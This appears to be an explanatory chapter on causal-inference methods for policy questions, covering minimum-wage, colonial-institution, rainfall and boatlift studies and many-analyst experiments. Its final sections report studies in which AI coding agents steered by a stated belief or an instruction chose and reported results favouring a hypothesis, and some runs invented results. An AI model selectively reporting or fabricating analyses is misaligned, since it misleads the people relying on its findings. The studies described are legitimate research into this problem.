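An AI system asked what the reforms did should therefore list what else changed at the time and say which of those changes' effects are included in the gap. To separate the effects, an analyst needs cases in which one change happened without the others. The end of Soviet support is close to such a case, because the state still ran almost the whole economy while Cuban output fell by about a third between 1989 and 1993. The fall is evidence of how much Cuba had come to depend on Soviet trade by the 1980s, but Soviet support may have been worth much less in 1961,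 when Cuba had only just lost its American market.

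## Finding and checking natural experiments

Soviet support for Cuba ended because of events in Moscow, so its end is more informative than changes that Cuba's government chose in response to its economy. In a *natural experiment*, chance, a rule or an outside event assigns a policy in a way unrelated to the confounders. Researchers have found natural experiments in lotteries, state borders, rainfall and eligibility rules, and use three main designs to estimate policy effects from them. Each design depends on an assumption that data checks can disprove but not confirm.

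### The New Jersey minimum wage

On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept its at $4.25. For *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states shortly before the rise and again seven to eight months after it. They counted two part-time workers as one full-time worker.

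| Average workers per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

*Difference-in-differences* subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (NJ<sub>after</sub> − NJ<sub>before</sub>) − (PA<sub>after</sub> − PA<sub>before</sub>) = 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75.

The published figure, calculated from unrounded averages, is 2.76. Comparing each state with itself removes the effect of anything about the state that stayed fixed, such as New Jersey's smaller restaurants. Subtracting Pennsylvania's change removes the effect of anything that affected both states equally, such as the recession. The standard error is 1.36, so the 95% range is about 0.1 to 5.4 workers.

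Like the carry-law estimates, this one assumes parallel trends, here between New Jersey and Pennsylvania. On that assumption, average staffing at New Jersey's restaurants would have fallen from 20.44 to 18.28 workers without the law, the same drop of 2.16 as in Pennsylvania. Most of the estimated gain comes from this predicted fall, because staffing in New Jersey actually rose by only 0.59 workers. If staffing would have stayed the same without the law, that rise is the whole effect.

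Card and Krueger had a good way to check the assumption, because some New Jersey restaurants already paid $5.00 or more and the law hardly affected them. These restaurants lost 2.04 workers on average, almost the same as Pennsylvania's, while New Jersey restaurants that had paid $4.25 gained 1.32. But the survey covered only one date before the minimum wage rose, so it could not show whether employment in the two states had been moving together in earlier years.

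Whether trends are parallel also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose employment falls from 100 to 80 in a state without a policy and from 50 to 40 in a state with one. Comparing the number of jobs lost suggests the policy saved ten jobs, but comparing percentages suggests it had no effect, because both states lost 20%. The choice mattered in New Jersey too. When Card and Krueger analysed each restaurant's percentage change, they estimated a gain of 5% with a standard error of 5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

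### The argument over the restaurants

Neumark and Wascher, in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, replaced the telephone answers with payroll records from 230 restaurants and found that employment in New Jersey fell by 4.6% relative to Pennsylvania. The telephone data had implied a rise of 17.6% for comparable restaurants. Employment changes also varied three times as much in the telephone data, which suggested that managers had given inaccurate figures.

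Card and Krueger then obtained the payroll reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. They published the results first in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* (1998) and then in a 2000 reply to their critics, again titled *Minimum Wages and Employment*. New Jersey's restaurants gained about half a worker each relative to those in the seven Pennsylvania counties from the original survey, with a standard error of one worker. The gain was 0.7%, with a 95% range of about −5% to +6%, which just includes Neumark and Wascher's estimate.

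The reply also traced the source of the 4.6% fall. Richard Berman of the Employment Policies Institute, which had restaurant industry support, had collected the first part of the critics' sample, and Neumark and Wascher had collected most of the rest.

| Sample of payroll records | New Jersey's change relative to Pennsylvania (full-time workers per restaurant) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Berman's restaurants | −1.28 | 0.63 |
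| Neumark and Wascher's own | −0.05 | 0.61 |
| All combined | −0.85 | 0.49 |

One Burger King franchisee had supplied the records for all 23 Pennsylvania restaurants in Berman's part of the data. Some records also covered weekly pay periods and others fortnightly ones, so Thanksgiving and a December storm affected them differently. After adjusting for this, Card and Krueger found almost identical growth in the two states.

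In October 1996 a federal increase from $4.25 to $4.75 raised the minimum wage in Pennsylvania but not in New Jersey, where it was already higher. This reversed the 1992 experiment, in which only New Jersey's minimum rose. Over the following year, fast-food employment grew by 10% in the seven Pennsylvania counties and by 2% in New Jersey. Card and Krueger doubted that the higher wage had caused Pennsylvania's growth. But if it hadn't, employment growth in the two states differed by eight percentage points for other reasons, and a difference that large in 1992 could have hidden a 4.6% fall caused by the wage increase or made it look as if there had been one. The 1996 evidence therefore counts against large job losses, and also against relying too much on a comparison of two states. The 1992 increase probably had a small effect on employment, but we can't tell from the data whether it was positive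 or negative.

A similar dispute is under way about California, which set a $20 minimum wage for large fast-food chains in April 2024. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) estimated that the law raised fast-food wages by about 7%. A conventional difference-in-differences gave an employment loss of 0.19% for each 1% rise in wages, or about 1.3% in total. Reweighting the comparison states to match California's earlier path cut the loss to about 0.3%. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) used the same two government data series and put the loss at about 3.5% after two years. The chains' records are far better than a telephone survey, so most of this disagreement is about what would have happened at California's restaurants without the law.

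### Instrumental variables

Difference-in-differences needs a comparison group whose outcomes would have changed in the same way as the treated group's if there had been no policy. Instrumental variables need something that pushed some people or places toward a policy and affected the outcome only through that policy.

Suppose a city holds a lottery for places on a job-training course. Sixty percent of the winners take the course, and 20% of the losers find a similar course elsewhere. A year later, the winners earn $400 more on average than the losers. The lottery raised the share who trained by 40 percentage points, so if it affected earnings only through training, the effect of the course is $400 / 0.40 = $1,000. Comparing everyone who trained with everyone who did not would be misleading, because ambitious people are more likely to train.

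In symbols, let *z* be the instrument (winning), *r* the policy (training) and *y* the outcome (earnings):

r = βz + v  
y = αr + e.

Here α is the effect we want, β is how strongly the instrument moves the policy, and *v* and *e* are everything else. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

y = αβz + (αv + e).

Comparing the earnings of lottery winners and losers therefore estimates αβ, which is 400. Comparing their training rates estimates β, which is 0.40. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives an estimate of α. This works because the lottery is unrelated to *v* and *e*, which include ambition.

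If the course helps some people more than others, the $1,000 is the average effect for the 40% of applicants who would train only if they won the lottery. This assumes that nobody trained only because they lost. The lottery provides no estimate for the 20% who would have trained anyway or the 40% who would not have trained even if they had won.

The *exclusion restriction* is the claim that the instrument affects the outcome only through the policy. If the claim is wrong, dividing by β magnifies the resulting error. For example, if winning the lottery also raised earnings by $50 in some way other than through training, the estimate would be 50 / 0.40 = $125 too high. If the lottery raised training by only 2 percentage points, the same $50 would make the estimate $2,500 too high. Analysts can test whether an instrument is strong by estimating β, but they can't test the exclusion restriction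 directly because *e* is unobserved.

### Settler deaths and property rights

The best-known use of an instrument for a national question is a 2001 article by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson on whether secure property rights make countries rich. A correlation between property rights and wealth would not show this, because rich countries can also afford better courts. They argued that Europeans settled where they expected to survive and set up institutions there that protected property. Where disease killed many settlers, Europeans set up institutions to extract wealth. Since these institutions tended to last, the death rate that settlers faced centuries ago could serve as an instrument for property rights today.

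The article estimated that one extra point on a ten-point scale of protection against expropriation raised the logarithm of income per person by 0.94, which multiplies income by about 2.6. An ordinary regression gave 0.52.

Albouy (2012) checked the sources for the death rates in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders. For the other 36, the article used rates from elsewhere. The rates for seven countries, including Angola and Uganda, came from three French campaigns in western Mali. Mali's own rate, 2,940 deaths per 1,000 soldiers a year, came from a two-month yellow fever epidemic that killed about half of one force. The article multiplied the toll by six to get an annual rate. The rates for 16 Latin American countries were based on 19 deaths among bishops, scaled up to match the death rate of French soldiers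 in Mexico.

Albouy also objected to mixing the death rates of soldiers in barracks with those of soldiers on campaign, who died of disease more often because they had worse water, food and shelter. The article used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor, which would create part of the correlation it reported. The table shows how β, the link between the logarithm of the death rate and property rights, changes with each correction.

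| Data | Countries | β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | −0.61 | 0.17 |
| Without borrowed rates | 28 | −0.59 | 0.19 |
| Adjusting for campaigns and for rates from African labourers | 64 | −0.45 | 0.18 |
| Both corrections | 28 | −0.35 | 0.22 |
| Both, with extra death rates the three economists supplied in 2005 | 34 | −0.41 | 0.20 |

In the fourth row, the 95% range for β runs from about −0.8 to +0.1, which includes zero. The estimate of α has β as its denominator, so α could be almost anything. Albouy found that the corrected ranges for the effect of property rights were often infinite.

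Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012), in a reply also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, objected to discarding almost 60% of the countries when armies, doctors and life insurers had published so much about deaths in the colonies. They disputed Albouy's classification of campaigns in at least ten cases. They also showed that the weak result in the smallest sample depended heavily on the Gambia, which had a very high death rate but a fairly good score for property rights. When they capped death rates at 250 per 1,000, the original finding held even with Albouy's 28 countries. They reasoned that a settler facing a one in four chance of dying within a year would already stay away, so higher rates should make no difference. Albouy considered the cap arbitrary and noted that it removes much of the variation within Africa.

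The cap is sensible, but a finding that depends on how one small country is treated is fragile. Better archival work could improve the death rate estimates, and AI systems that read old medical and insurance records in bulk might do much of it. Even perfectly accurate death rates would leave the exclusion restriction in doubt. Albouy points out that Europeans who settled in Canada or New Zealand "imported their entire civilization". They brought schooling and trade links as well as property law. If half of the link between settler deaths and modern income runs through those other channels, the effect of property rights is 0.47 instead of 0.94.

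The argument started again when the three economists shared the Nobel prize in 2024. *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reported a colleague's worry that the data could support almost any theory, but noted that this would not make the prizewinners' theory wrong.

### What else rain affects

Rain looks like an ideal instrument because no government controls it. In 2004 Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall to study whether falling incomes cause civil war in Africa. Drought lowers farm incomes, so if wars are more common after drought, the lost income may be the reason.

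But rain also makes it harder for armies to move. Miguel and colleagues tested this and found no effect of rainfall on the extent of usable roads. A World Bank blog post argued that the test was not definitive, because a heavy rainy season in Zambia can cut off whole districts for months. Suppose a drought lowers income by 5% and raises the risk of war by 3 percentage points. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.6 points of risk for every 1% of income lost. If dry roads account for one of the three points, the true figure is 0.4 points.

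Heather Sarsons found a cleverer check, which the Harvard blog post *Rainfall* publicized. In Indian districts downstream of irrigation dams, farm income depends much less on rain. If rain caused riots only through income, it should have predicted them less well in those districts, but it predicted them equally well. This is a placebo test, which measures the instrument's effect where the supposed channel is weak.

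Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* generalised the problem. Different studies use rain as an instrument for income, voter turnout and protest size. Each effect of rain that one study finds is a possible second channel from rain to the outcome in all the others. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that could violate the exclusion restriction in this way. Many of the links were strong enough to overturn existing results. Not every link matters in every setting, so a study can still be credible if it shows that the relevant channels are weak.

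Rain also creates false patterns because neighbouring places tend to get rain at the same time. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) showed by simulation that when outcomes also follow regional trends, standard tests can find an effect where none exists up to 99% of the time. It found the same problem in a study of rain and voter turnout in Norway by testing whether turnout was also correlated with rain on days without an election.

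An AI system is well suited to Mellon's kind of search because it can read thousands of studies and list everything researchers have linked to an instrument. A user who receives an estimate based on an instrument should ask for that list. A short list may only mean that few people have studied the instrument.

### Regression discontinuity

Many programmes have a cutoff, such as a poverty rate, an exam mark or an age. *Regression discontinuity* compares cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it. If *X* is the score that decides eligibility and *c* is the cutoff, the effect is the jump in the average outcome at *c*:

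τ = lim<sub>x↓c</sub> E(Y | X = x) − lim<sub>x↑c</sub> E(Y | X = x).

The first term is the average outcome as the score approaches the cutoff from above, and the second is the average as it approaches from below.

Suppose a government gives school grants to districts with a poverty rate of at least 30%. The grants raise school completion by 4 percentage points, and each extra point of poverty lowers it by 1 point. If an analyst compares all districts within five points of the cutoff, the average poverty rate will be about 32.5% in the grant districts and 27.5% in the others. The grant districts will appear to do 1 point worse (4 − 5 = −1), even though the grants helped. Within one point of the cutoff, the comparison gives +3. Fitting a separate line on each side and measuring the gap between them at 30% gives the correct +4, as long as the lines are roughly straight. But if 200 districts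 lie within five points, only about 40 lie within one, and the standard error more than doubles. A better analyst can't add to the few cases that lie right at a cutoff.

The design assumes that everything else changes smoothly at the cutoff. It fails if districts can adjust their reported poverty to qualify. Suspiciously many districts will then report 30% and few will report 29%, so the analyst should plot the number of districts at each poverty rate. Districts on either side of the cutoff should also have had similar completion rates before the grants began, and completion rates should not jump at false cutoffs such as 25%. The analyst also needs to check whether any other programme uses the same threshold.

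Close elections show why these checks matter. Researchers had treated very narrow wins as random so that they could measure how winning affects a party's later success. In *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*, Caughey and Sekhon (2011) found that narrow winners of US House seats had more money and experience before the vote than narrow losers. Eggers and colleagues (2015) then examined more than 40,000 close races in many countries and found that the imbalance in the postwar House was an exception.

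Even a perfect discontinuity estimate applies only near the cutoff. The 4-point estimate in the example is for districts where about 30% of people are poor. It would help a government decide whether to move the threshold to 29%, but it is weak evidence about districts with 60% poverty, where the same grant might do far more or far less.

### Several answers from one boatlift

In April 1980 Fidel Castro announced that Cubans who wanted to leave could do so from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 went to the United States within months, and about half settled in Miami, where they increased the labour force by roughly 7%. Castro's decision had nothing to do with Miami's job market, so economists have used the migration for decades to study how immigration affects local wages.

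In *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (1990), David Card compared Miami with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa and found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers, even among earlier Cuban immigrants. In *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017), George Borjas argued that Card had looked at the wrong people, because most of the new arrivals had not finished high school. Borjas examined non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 without a diploma and found that their wages fell by 10% to 30%.

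Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov (2019), in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, also studied workers without a diploma but included women, younger workers and non-Cuban Hispanics. They used a larger version of the government survey and found no significant difference in wages between Miami and a synthetic control. They attributed the large wage drop in Borjas's study to measurement error in small samples, since his narrower group contained only about 20 men a year in one of the surveys.

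Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt (2019), in *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, found a more specific cause. In 1980 the share of Black men in that small Miami group rose sharply because the survey had begun to reach more low-income Black men, who earned less on average. This change was unrelated to the boatlift, but it could lower the group's average wage without changing anyone's pay. Suppose Black men in the group earn $4 an hour and the others $6. If the share of Black men rises from a third to two thirds, the average falls from $5.33 to $4.67, or by 12.5%. Borjas replied that wages still fell after adjusting for race.

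| Study | Workers compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Less-skilled workers generally | No effect |
| Borjas | Non-Hispanic men aged 25–59 without a diploma | Wages fell by 10% to 30% |
| Peri and Yasenov | Non-Cubans without a diploma, including women | No significant effect |
| Clemens and Hunt | Borjas's group, allowing for its changed racial make-up | The change in the sample can explain the fall |

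Borjas had a good reason to look at the workers most likely to compete with the new arrivals. But the survey contains too few of them, and the change in who answered it is a simpler explanation than the boatlift for the sudden fall in their average wage. The evidence favours a small effect on most workers in Miami. The effect on the group Borjas studied remains uncertain, and new analysis can't add more of those men to the 1980 sample.

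Studying a single city can also mislead, because ordinary local ups and downs can look like a large policy effect or cancel one out. In 1994 thousands of Cubans again set out for Florida, but the US government diverted most of them to its base at Guantánamo Bay. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger (1999), in *Empirical Strategies in Labor Economics*, applied Card's method to this episode and found that Black unemployment in Miami appeared to rise by about 6 percentage points relative to the comparison cities. If the migrants had landed in Miami, the rise would have looked like an effect of immigration.

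### Audits of published studies

New Jersey and Miami attracted unusual scrutiny because they were famous. Several teams have since rechecked large groups of ordinary studies.

Lal, Lockhart, Xu and Zu (2024), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, replicated 67 studies that used instruments. The original researchers had often overestimated the strength of their instruments and underestimated their uncertainty. In most of the studies, the instrumental estimate was much larger than the ordinary regression estimate, and among instruments that came from nature or history, the gap tended to be wider for weaker ones. Small violations of the exclusion restriction would produce this pattern, because the resulting bias is divided by the instrument's effect on the treatment, which is small when the instrument is weak.

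Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2023) collected every regression discontinuity finding that leading political science journals published from 2009 to 2018. *On the Reliability of Published Findings Using the Regression Discontinuity Design in Political Science* reports that the estimates bunched just above the threshold for statistical significance, and that most studies had too little data to detect any but large effects. Reanalysis suggested that researchers had seldom searched for versions of their analysis that gave favourable results, though many had used methods that made their standard errors too small.

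In *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, Chiu, Lan, Liu and Xu reanalysed 49 studies that followed places or people over time, most of which relied on the parallel trends assumption. They found clear violations of it in only a few. Many of the others offered too little evidence to support the assumption, and many had too little data to detect an effect once the analysis allowed for modest violations. Estimates from newer methods usually had the same sign as the originals but were much more variable.

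Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, looked for selective reporting in more than 21,000 statistical tests from 25 economics journals. If researchers and editors favour significant results, too many published results will fall just past the significance threshold and too few just short of it. This distortion was greatest in tests that used instrumental variables, followed by difference-in-differences, and smaller in those that used randomized trials or regression discontinuity. The top five journals had no less distortion than the others.

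Selection of this kind exaggerates effects even when every study is done honestly. Suppose a policy's true effect is 1, every study estimates it with a standard error of 1, and journals publish only significant results. About 17% of the studies will be published, and their estimates will average about 2.5. A language model that learns from the published studies will learn that the effect is about 2.5. Reading more published studies will not help, because the other 83% remain unpublished. The model could still use the cluster of results near the significance threshold to infer that studies are missing, and lower its estimate accordingly.

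AI might also help with the audits, each of which took a team of specialists a lot of work. In *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences*, Rovera, Burlacu and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether language models can identify a paper's research design and judge how well the researchers applied it. Experts answered detailed questions about 140 papers, and three of them read the same 24. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among these three was 0.93 on which design a paper used but only 0.75 on how well it was applied. Agreement was lower still for difference-in-differences (0.69) and instruments (0.68).

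The language models did worst on instruments overall. The strongest one tested, GPT-5.1, is now well behind the best systems, so these results probably understate what AI can do. But experts will still disagree about instruments after these models are replaced, and if specialists can't agree on whether an instrument is credible, there is no accepted answer to check an AI's verdict against. An AI system that rates a study should therefore report which checks the authors ran and what they found, so that readers can see the basis for the rating.

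### Choices that no accident assigns

Accidents and cutoffs usually determine small things, such as which applicants get a training place, which districts get a grant, or which of two neighbouring states has a higher minimum wage in a given year. Governments do not decide at random whether to join a currency union, nationalise industry or adopt an industrial strategy.

An AI system could find many more natural experiments than people have. Administrative records that no economist has read probably contain forgotten lotteries, clerical errors and odd eligibility rules. Finding these would greatly improve knowledge of programmes that reach some people and not others. It would add much less about national strategies, because few such accidents have happened at the national level.

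The division of Korea in 1945 is one of the rare exceptions. Two American officers chose the 38th parallel in a hurry, with little knowledge of the country. South Korea is now many times richer than the North, and it is hard to attribute the gap to culture because the line was arbitrary and the two sides shared a language and a long history. But, as in Cuba, many things changed together, including ownership of industry, trading partners, foreign aid and rulers. The comparison provides strong evidence that the combined changes mattered, but almost none about whether South Korea's export subsidies did.

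## Measuring how far the answer depends on the analyst

The estimated effect of right-to-carry laws changed sign with the choice of control variables, and the estimate for West Germany no longer ranked first among its placebos when a replication left out the United States. In both disputes, competent people analysed much the same data and disagreed. Researchers can measure how much results depend on the analyst by giving many analysts the same data and question.

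### Seventy-three teams and one survey

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every team received data from a long-running international survey that asks whether the government should be responsible for six things, including jobs, health care and housing. The data covered 31 mostly rich countries and up to five years between 1985 and 2016. The teams also received each country's immigrant *stock*, the share of residents born abroad, and *flow*, the net change in that stock. Teams had to submit a plan before running their models, and everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of their results.

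The 71 teams with numerical results ran 1,253 models, from 1 to 124 per team. Just over half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for stock and flow, so there were 89 conclusions. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged in 12 that the data could not test it.

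To explain the differences, Breznau and colleagues then recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include. These decisions explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, the researchers' expertise and beliefs explained at most 1.2%, and about 95% remained unexplained. The unexplained variation is not necessarily random, because a decision may matter only in combination with others, and there were too few teams to test more than a few decisions together. The teams also interpreted similar numbers differently. The share of a team's estimates that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

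Some of the disagreement came from how loosely the question was posed. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that two measures of immigration and six outcomes make several hypotheses, not one. For example, immigration could reduce support for public housing without affecting support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points are fair. Officials often ask questions this loosely, and an adviser can remove part of the spread in results by specifying the policy and the outcome before anyone looks at the data.

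### Whether the researchers' politics mattered

Before seeing the data, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The first analysis found no significant link between their attitudes and their results. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) argued that this analysis missed the link because it adjusted for the teams' modelling decisions. If ideology affects results through those decisions, adjusting for them removes the effect, just as adjusting for court quality removes part of the effect of a policy that improves the courts.

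The average estimate was 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration and −0.019 for teams that opposed it, a gap of 0.033 in standard deviation (SD) units, which divide an effect by the usual spread of the outcome. After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines and experience, Borjas and Breznau put the gap at 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. Five decisions accounted for 68% of it:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one score
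- whether to use the stock or the flow
- whether to model country-years as groups
- whether to include every country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

Only nine teams opposed immigration, which Borjas and Breznau acknowledge is very few.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the result to a coding error that in effect excluded four teams whose results contradicted it. As the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains, the adjustment compares teams within the same category of disciplines, and each of these four was alone in its category, so it had no team to be compared with. With a different coding that includes them, the ideology effect is no longer significant. Breznau and Borjas (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied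 that nothing in the comment warranted a correction. They added that their critics had checked more than ten studies and found all of them fragile, and that this might itself be a sign of bias.

Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of the analysis and found an ideology effect, significant at the 0.10 level, in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found a significant effect in only three, all close to the original. The share of versions that show an effect therefore depends heavily on who chose the versions. Given the small raw gap and the nine teams, it is uncertain whether politics affected the human results at all.

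The human data also don't include the analyses that teams tried and discarded. Borjas and Breznau suggest that a researcher might stop looking once a result fits an appealing story, but they could not check. AI agents can log every analysis they run, so researchers can use them to study this.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave the same survey data to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some copies were told that they were scientists who wanted tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration generally undermines support for welfare, and others that they were scientists with the opposite views. All the copies were given the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none were told to look for a particular result.

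Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten *specifications*, or complete sets of choices about the outcome, the measure of immigration, the sample, the control variables and the statistical method, in each round. It could see its earlier results when choosing what to try next. After 100 specifications, it picked one as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each belief and repeated the experiment with questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight, for 160 reports in all. In all four experiments, agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results.

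On immigration, the average results of the two groups differed by 0.020. Miao and colleagues compare this with a gap of 0.028 between human teams, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. Two problems weaken this comparison. First, the 0.028 compares teams that believed the hypothesis with teams that doubted it, not opponents of immigration with supporters, and the original study found no significant effect of such beliefs. Second, the original study published its estimates in standard deviations, while the agents reported changes in the probability of supporting a policy, so the 72% mixes two scales unless someone converted one into the other.

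A test on scrambled data provides better evidence that the prompts mattered. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, so Sweden in 1996 might get Japan's figures for 2006. Shuffling removed any real link between immigration and attitudes, yet the two groups still differed by 0.008, or 40% of the original gap. This difference must have come from the agents' choices.

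Reviewers seldom objected. A separate AI system, GPT-5.4, looked for serious methodological errors and passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 reports, and at least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of them. Their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a pass is a weak endorsement. The reviewers also saw only a summary of the chosen specification, not the 99 that the agent had rejected. Readers of published papers usually don't see the rejected specifications either.

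### How a belief gets into the result

In the first round, the two groups' average results were almost the same. The gap grew over the next nine rounds, which Miao and colleagues call *exploration*, and grew again when each agent picked its main finding, which they call *selection*.

In the logs, two agents with opposing beliefs ran a simple regression and got essentially the same negative estimate. The agent with anti-immigration views recorded it as a consistent finding. The other decided that differences between countries had probably distorted the estimate, and planned to adjust for them. Adjusting was reasonable, but an agent that looks for flaws only in unwelcome results will end up with results that favour its beliefs. The odds that an agent would use the flow of immigrants as its measure were also about twice as high with pro-immigration views. Specifications that used the flow were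 more likely to give positive estimates, while those that used the stock were more likely to give negative ones.

Selection can create a gap between the two agents' reports even if both explore in the same way and the regressions they report contain no mistakes. Suppose immigration has no effect, and the estimates from 100 specifications scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. If one agent picks at random among the positive estimates and the other among the negative ones, their reports will differ by 0.016 on average. If the estimates are independent and one agent picks the highest and the other the lowest, the reports will differ by about 0.05.

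Specifying the question more precisely helps but does not solve the problem. When Miao and colleagues required every agent to use the stock of immigrants and a single combined score for attitudes, the two groups still disagreed. The agents could still choose the countries, years, control variables and method.

### The m-value

A p-value measures how unusual a result would be by chance, but it takes the analyst's method as given. Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, which keeps the data fixed and asks how unusual the result is among defensible ways of analysing them. If *T* is the result of a specification drawn at random from the defensible ones and *t*<sub>0</sub> is the reported result, then

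m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t<sub>0</sub>), P(T ≥ t<sub>0</sub>)}.

The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of specifications with results at least as low as the reported one and the share with results at least as high. If analysts picked their specifications at random from the same set, 5% of their reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

To estimate the m-value, Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents with each of the two beliefs and 20 with neither. The runs cost about $100 and produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed the AI review. Suppose a study reports a strongly positive effect, and only 66 of the 4,392 specifications give a result at least that high. The share is 0.015, and the m-value is twice that, 0.03. This estimate is less precise than one from 4,392 independent analyses, because the specifications come from only 60 runs and those from the same run resemble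 each other. If all 66 came from one agent, the estimate would be very unreliable.

In this set, 71% of the estimates were negative. The middle 95% of them ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. That range was 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% range from a single analysis, so an adviser who reports only one model's margin of error would leave out most of the uncertainty.

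Miao and colleagues also calculated m-values for 897 results from the human teams. Of these, 13.5% were below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if results were picked at random. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' m-values were below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. They interpret this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people used good methods that the agents rarely tried, since about a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents never used.

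The m-value also depends on which analyses count as defensible. LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025) summarises Auspurg's argument that including unjustified models can greatly exaggerate uncertainty, and that a few thoughtful models are a better test than billions of regressions. The objection applies here because the prompt told agents to vary seven kinds of choice in every round, which encourages them to try analyses they would not otherwise defend. Weak specifications widen the range of results, which makes an extreme claim look more ordinary. The AI review removed some of these specifications, but the human reviewers' low agreement shows how unclear the boundary is between defensible and indefensible analyses.

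The most serious limit of the m-value is that it cannot detect a bias that most or all of the analyses share. In world B, where strong institutions produce both the policy and the success, the policy has no effect, but adopters do well 40 percentage points more often than non-adopters. Suppose 98 of 100 analyses ignore institutions and estimate an effect close to 0.40, while two adjust for institutions and find zero. A report of 0.40 has a high m-value because it is typical. The correct report of zero has an m-value of 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, which marks it as suspicious.

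The same thing can happen when agents favour one research design. Project APE, in which AI agents write whole policy evaluations, relies heavily on difference-in-differences. If such agents supplied the comparison set, nearly every specification in it would assume parallel trends, and the m-value would not show what happens if that assumption is wrong.

### Belief compared with instruction

Two other studies from 2026 tried to steer AI analysts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran four language models 4,946 times on three questions and told them in advance which quantity to estimate. Some prompts described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and others told the models to look for evidence supporting it. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results.

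Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) reused the immigration data in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, running Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each per prompt. In one prompt, they described the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. In another, they told it to select the defensible results that best fitted this hypothesis.

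| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| Effect of a stated belief | Opposing beliefs led to different average results | Modest change in how often agents supported the hypothesis | No detectable change in estimates or conclusions |
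| Effect of an instruction to find support | Not tested | Support 34 to 66 percentage points higher than among sceptical agents | Support rose from 10% to 90% of runs for Claude Code, and from 15% to 25% for Codex |

All three studies found that competent analyses of the same data can give both positive and negative estimates. Two of them told agents to find support, and both found that this instruction can change conclusions a great deal. The 66-point difference came from analyses of a randomized trial of AI help for programmers, so agents reached different conclusions even though randomization had dealt with the confounders.

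The studies disagree about whether a belief alone is enough to steer an agent. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, reminded the agents of their views before every round and made them choose one result. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none and averaged all the statistical models in each run, which would hide any tendency of an agent to favour one of its results. The studies also used different AI models. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and an experiment that varied them one at a time could show which does. Stronger AI models have since replaced most of those tested, and they may be easier or harder to steer.

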